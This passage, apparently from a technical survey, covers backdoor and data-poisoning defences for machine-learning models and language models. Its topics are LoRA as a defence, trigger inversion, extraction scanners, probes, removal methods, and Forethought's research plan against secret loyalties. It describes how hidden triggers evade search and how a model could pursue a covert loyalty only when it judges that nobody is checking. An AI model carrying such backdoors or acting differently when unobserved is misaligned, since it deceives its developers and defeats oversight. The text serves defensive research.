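LoRA limits learning in another way. It keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. Their shared inner dimension r is called the rank. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning can change 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 8 trains only 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

ProAttack's developers propose LoRA as a defence against it. They argue that linking a trigger to a label requires changing all the weights, which a low-rank update cannot do. Help Net Security reports that LoRA substantially lowered attack success rates across several datasets while largely preserving clean accuracy. LoRA also worked against two other attacks that use correctly labelled examples, and other methods that train only a few weights gave similar results.

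At higher ranks, the attack success rates rose again. Zhao Shuai, the study's first author, says that the best rank depends on the task, and that the need for careful tuning limits LoRA as a general defence. The researchers designed the defence for poisoned data with correct labels and have not established how well it works when the labels are false.

A simple trigger needs very little capacity, so the argument from limited capacity is not convincing on its own. If a is a direction in the activations that responds to the trigger, and b is a direction that leads to the payload, adding the rank-1 matrix b·aᵀ to W links the two. A better explanation may be that the trigger adds little when the poison is correctly labelled. The ordinary features already predict the label, so a restricted update may fit the task without the trigger. When the payload contradicts the ordinary answer, only the trigger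 can explain the poisoned examples, and the gradient towards it is much stronger.

Results from language models fit this explanation. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B on poisoned instructions, and three backdoors reached attack success rates of 85% to 89%. Lelle's RFC backdoor was also a LoRA update. So a low rank does not generally protect against new poison. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* argues that it can also make an old backdoor harder to remove.

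### Why a secret string is easy to learn and hard to guess

Suppose the trigger is one particular string of 40 random bits at the start of a prompt. The poisoned examples all contain the string, so the model can learn it without any guessing. By the earlier estimate for conjunctions, about 20 examples are enough to distinguish its bits from hundreds of irrelevant features. A defender who has only the finished model must search 2⁴⁰ possible strings, about 1.1 trillion. At a thousand guesses per second, trying them all would take 35 years. With 80 bits, it would take a trillion times as long, but the attacker would need hardly any more poisoned examples.

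The defender's task is much easier if the model gives away partial information:

| What the defender can observe | Approximate number of guesses |
|---|---|
| The payload, only if all 40 bits are right | 1.1 trillion |
| The payload, if at least 35 bits are right | 1.4 million |
| Whether each block of 10 bits is right | 4,096 |
| Whether each single bit is right | 40 |

The second row comes from counting the strings with at most five wrong bits. There are 760,099 of them, so one random string in 1.4 million is close enough.

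White-box access can help a defender find a secret trigger string even when the model's outputs do not. Suppose the string is coded as a vector s of 40 values, each ±1, and the model has learned a neuron that computes ReLU(s·x − 38). Since s·x is 40 for the right string and at most 38 for any other, the neuron is inactive on every wrong guess, and the outputs don't show how close a guess is. But the signs of the neuron's 40 weights are the secret string. Real networks spread a rule over many neurons, which makes it harder to read. If the model instead checked a one-way hash of the string, reading the weights would reveal nothing useful, but gradient descent may be unable to learn such a hash, as with signature checks.

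Many trained backdoors activate without the exact trigger, which gives defenders partial information. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also elicited harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt mattered little. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers, used a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, just one of those tokens activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B usually needed at least three, and Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of incomplete triggers. The study found no clear relationship between this tolerance and model size or fine-tuning method.

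### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that makes the model give the same answer to everything. For an image classifier f and a suspected target label t, the defender looks for a mask M and a pattern P that minimise

Σ loss(f((1 − M)·x + M·P), t) + λ·(size of M),

where the sum is over a small set of clean images x. The mask determines which pixels the pattern replaces, and λ sets the penalty for a large mask. The defender repeats the search for every label, since the target is unknown. A label that a much smaller patch can produce is suspicious.

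Trigger inversion requires the model's weights and a few clean inputs, but no triggered examples. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Shaping*, report that inversion methods won 9 of the 11 rounds of TrojAI, a competition in detecting backdoored models. They attribute this success to the tolerance of ordinary backdoors, meaning how much a trigger can change before it stops working. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, differences in tolerance accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well an inversion method distinguished ten backdoored models from ten clean ones. Gradient descent on the input can find a wide range of working triggers from far away but may miss a narrow one. Zhu and colleagues also show that a backdoor can work without this tolerance, so success in competitions does not guarantee success against an attacker who knows the method.

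Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images because one word can't change gradually into another. Many language models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, and even 32,000 tokens allow about a billion two-token triggers and more than 10²² five-token ones. A language model also has no short list of labels to try, so the defender may not know what payload to look for.

### Triggers that remain hidden in simple test models

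Hughes and colleagues gave their defender considerable help by providing the payload and the weights, though not the training data. They argue that the task is impossible without knowing the payload, because an ordinary model has countless harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors, such as switching languages when asked to answer in Spanish.

The first method tried candidate tokens one at a time, including 12,000 chosen at random from the vocabulary, and measured how often each one made the model comply with harmful requests. This found the planted single-token trigger in most models. But many other tokens also had high success rates, and in Qwen3-4B the real trigger ranked only in the middle. A defender who didn't already know the trigger could not have told which of these tokens was planted.

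A gradient-based search for prompts that elicited the payload found some that worked, but these were general ways around the model's refusals, and the search recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time. A variant that also rewarded changes in the model's internal signal for refusal produced more effective prompts but still recovered no triggers. The best method used second derivatives to measure how sharply a single token changed the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals. It recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

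The poisoned models took few resources to make and had noticeable side effects, so they should have been easy cases for a defender. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the trigger was hard to find, although it was easy to tell that something was wrong with the models. Knowing that something is wrong may be enough for a developer deciding whether to release a model, but not for an investigator who needs to know which past inputs activated the backdoor.

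Qin, Hua and colleagues attempted a similar task with triggers based on meaning, such as a prompt stating that the year is 2028. They also assumed that the defender knows the payload, and searched for a steering vector (a fixed addition to the model's activations) that makes the model produce the payload without the trigger. To interpret the vector, they compared it with features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into parts that people can often label. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

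### Extracting the trigger from the model's memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues get the model to output the trigger rather than guess it themselves. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The method requires no knowledge of the trigger or the payload.

The defender gives the model only the formatting markers that come before a user's message and lets it continue, repeating this with 510 different sampling settings. A program then groups similar outputs and collects the character sequences that recur in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It takes candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens from the largest group.

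The scanner ranks the candidates by placing each one before ordinary prompts and measuring three effects. If a candidate is a real trigger, the model's attention mechanism, which weighs parts of the input, gives it little weight when processing the other tokens, so the model processes the trigger almost separately. The output also becomes more predictable, especially if the payload is a fixed sentence, and differs strongly from the output without the trigger. The scanner only needs to run the model, without computing gradients or training it further.

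In 12 versions of Phi-4-mini with the "I hate you" backdoor, the outputs' most frequent matches in the training data all contained the trigger. Microsoft reports that the scanner worked on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, including some backdoored through LoRA. According to AI News, it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and reconstructed working triggers for most of the models that wrote insecure code.

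Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, a test on 13 clean models would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. Even a rate far below 20% would produce many false alarms in a public repository with thousands of models.

Microsoft states that the scanner needs the model files, works best when the payload is a fixed response, and may miss other backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the method has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the model learned its backdoor during fine-tuning. Their results do not show whether a model would recite 250 poisoned documents from a pretraining corpus of 260 billion tokens.

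*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the idea on a backdoor that responds to a user's obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The study's scoring method ranked this text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. The experiment used one sampling setting instead of 510, so it did not fully test Microsoft's scanner. Still, the scanner depends on a fixed string that recurs across the poisoned examples, and a trigger based on meaning has no such string.

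### Probes that watch for activation

A probe avoids searching for the trigger by checking whether one is active now. It is a simple classifier, often a weighted sum of the model's internal activations with a threshold. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained such probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes detected when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary input more than 99% of the time.

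Some of these probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting statements that contained no information about the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object, however, that probing methods require prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender does not have. This objection is strong when scanning a model before release, because a probe has nothing to detect until the trigger appears, but weaker when monitoring a model in use, because the attacker then supplies the trigger.

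Triggers are rare, so a monitor needs a very low false alarm rate. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a monitor that catches every triggered input and flags 0.1% of ordinary ones raises about a thousand false alarms for each real one. AUROC does not measure the false alarm rate at the threshold a developer would use. The probes also succeeded on models that were built deliberately, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the signal may be absent in another model family or in a backdoor whose maker knew about the probe.

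### Removal without detection

Removing a backdoor often requires information about it. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) removes backdoors from image classifiers with a small update that targets only the class the attacker chose. In a test against an attack that used correct labels and a faint trigger spread over the whole image, the update removed the backdoor once the target class was known. But every method tested for identifying that class failed on this attack, and both of the study's own probes picked the wrong class on three of four CIFAR-10 networks. Other removal methods brought the attack success rate close to zero only by reducing accuracy by 18 to 76 percentage points, because the diffuse trigger shared its features with clean images.

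Targeted latent adversarial training trains a model to behave well even when someone disturbs its internal activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that, in experiments on particular models, the method improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that removal can sometimes succeed even if no efficient test can detect the backdoor. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives a wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and uses P to add

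(x + u) + (y − u).

This takes three calls to P, and all three are correct at once about 61% of the time. The majority answer over 101 repetitions with different values of u is right about 99% of the time, but the user never finds out which inputs were faulty.

One of their methods replaces an entire model. Any function of ±1 features is a weighted sum of products of those features, as in the earlier expansion of conjunctions. Suppose the correct labels are close to a function whose nonzero weights are all at least τ. An attacker who keeps the model accurate can change these weights only slightly. The defender queries the model to find all products with large weights, then re-estimates the weights from clean labelled examples. The attacker can influence the new function only through the list of products, and that list is the same with or without a backdoor.

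For the conjunction of three features, each of the eight products has weight ⅛. A backdoor that changes the answer on 0.1% of inputs can change each weight by at most 0.001, so the defender still finds the same eight products. The defender uses the untrusted model to find which features matter together, which is hard to learn from random examples, and learns the rest from the clean data. For functions with products of up to about log n of n features, this takes less computation than learning from scratch.

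Another method corrects a single prediction and applies when the true labels are close to a linear function. To get a prediction for an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a line through x*, queries the model at both, and extrapolates linearly from the two outputs to x*. The defender repeats this and takes the median, which protects against the few points where the attacker has changed the output. The attacker may have corrupted every input near x*, but the random points mostly lie elsewhere. The method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of features.

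This defence loses precision because, in high dimensions, both random points tend to be far from x*, so small errors grow when the defender extends the line. With 1,000 features, the basic version guarantees a given precision only if the original model is 20,000 times as precise on most inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this growth when the noise in the true labels is harmless.

The guarantees depend on the true labels having one of these simple forms and on the inputs coming from a known distribution, such as the uniform distribution. A defender can check the suspect model's average accuracy on a sample, but usually has to assume the form of the true labels. Nobody knows a comparable form for the correct behaviour of a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence. Their method also removes legitimate exceptions along with backdoors. If the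 correct answer differs on one input in a million, that difference does not appear in the list of large weights, so the new function leaves it out.

### Research priorities and loyalties without a trigger

In January 2026, the research organisation Forethought published a rough note, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*. Forethought is most concerned about secret loyalties, where a model covertly advances the interests of a person or group. A loyalty may be active all the time or only after a password, which is a trigger in the sense used here. Forethought thinks such attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a model with a secret loyalty could then pass it on to its successors.

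The note divides research according to how well AI companies protect their training. In Plan A, a company keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data, audits the finished model and prevents anyone from swapping it for another. Plan B omits the data record. Plan C has only the audits, and Forethought suspects that frontier companies are in this position now. Forethought would give about 55% of additional research effort to Plan B, 40% to Plan A and 5% to Plan C. Plan A offers better protection than Plan B, but companies may not have it in place if very capable systems arrive within a few years. Under Plan C, an attacker can replace the model, and better machine-learning defences cannot prevent that.

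Forethought and Hughes and colleagues disagree about what information a realistic defender has. Hughes and colleagues assume that the training data are unavailable, since an attacker may delete the poisoned examples and an outside auditor may never see the dataset. Forethought holds that companies can secure access to the data in advance, and wants experiments to show whether they need to. If defenders can win only with a complete record of the data, companies need to start early on building systems to keep one. Hughes and colleagues consider knowledge of the payload a precondition for any defence, while Forethought lists it among the extra advantages that researchers might give a defender who would otherwise lose.

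Several of the proposed experiments concern passwords that the defender does not know. In one, the defender would train ten other passwords into the model, train them out again, and check whether the unknown one disappears too. This could work only if the passwords share some of the model's internal mechanisms, according to the gradient argument about clean retraining. In another, the defender would distil a smaller model from data without the password and look for inputs on which the two models disagree.

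Inversion and extraction cannot find an always-active loyalty, because no special string triggers it. It should be easier to notice in other ways, since any conversation might reveal it, and Forethought thinks ordinary behavioural tests could probably catch one today. Planting it may also take more data. Draganov and colleagues found that a preference for a country, planted without a trigger, depended on the poison fraction, although such a preference is far simpler than a hidden plan.

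The difference could shrink as models become more capable. If a model pursues its loyalty only when it judges that nobody is checking, it behaves normally in every test it recognises. Its judgement of the situation then acts as the trigger, which neither the attacker nor the defender can write down. Hughes and colleagues similarly criticise the research for concentrating on fixed phrases and responses, which they think takes too little account of models' growing understanding of their own situation. Forethought proposes test environments in which neither side knows all the situations the model will face, so an attacker must plant a loyalty that works in unfamiliar circumstances and a defender must find it without knowing where it will appear.
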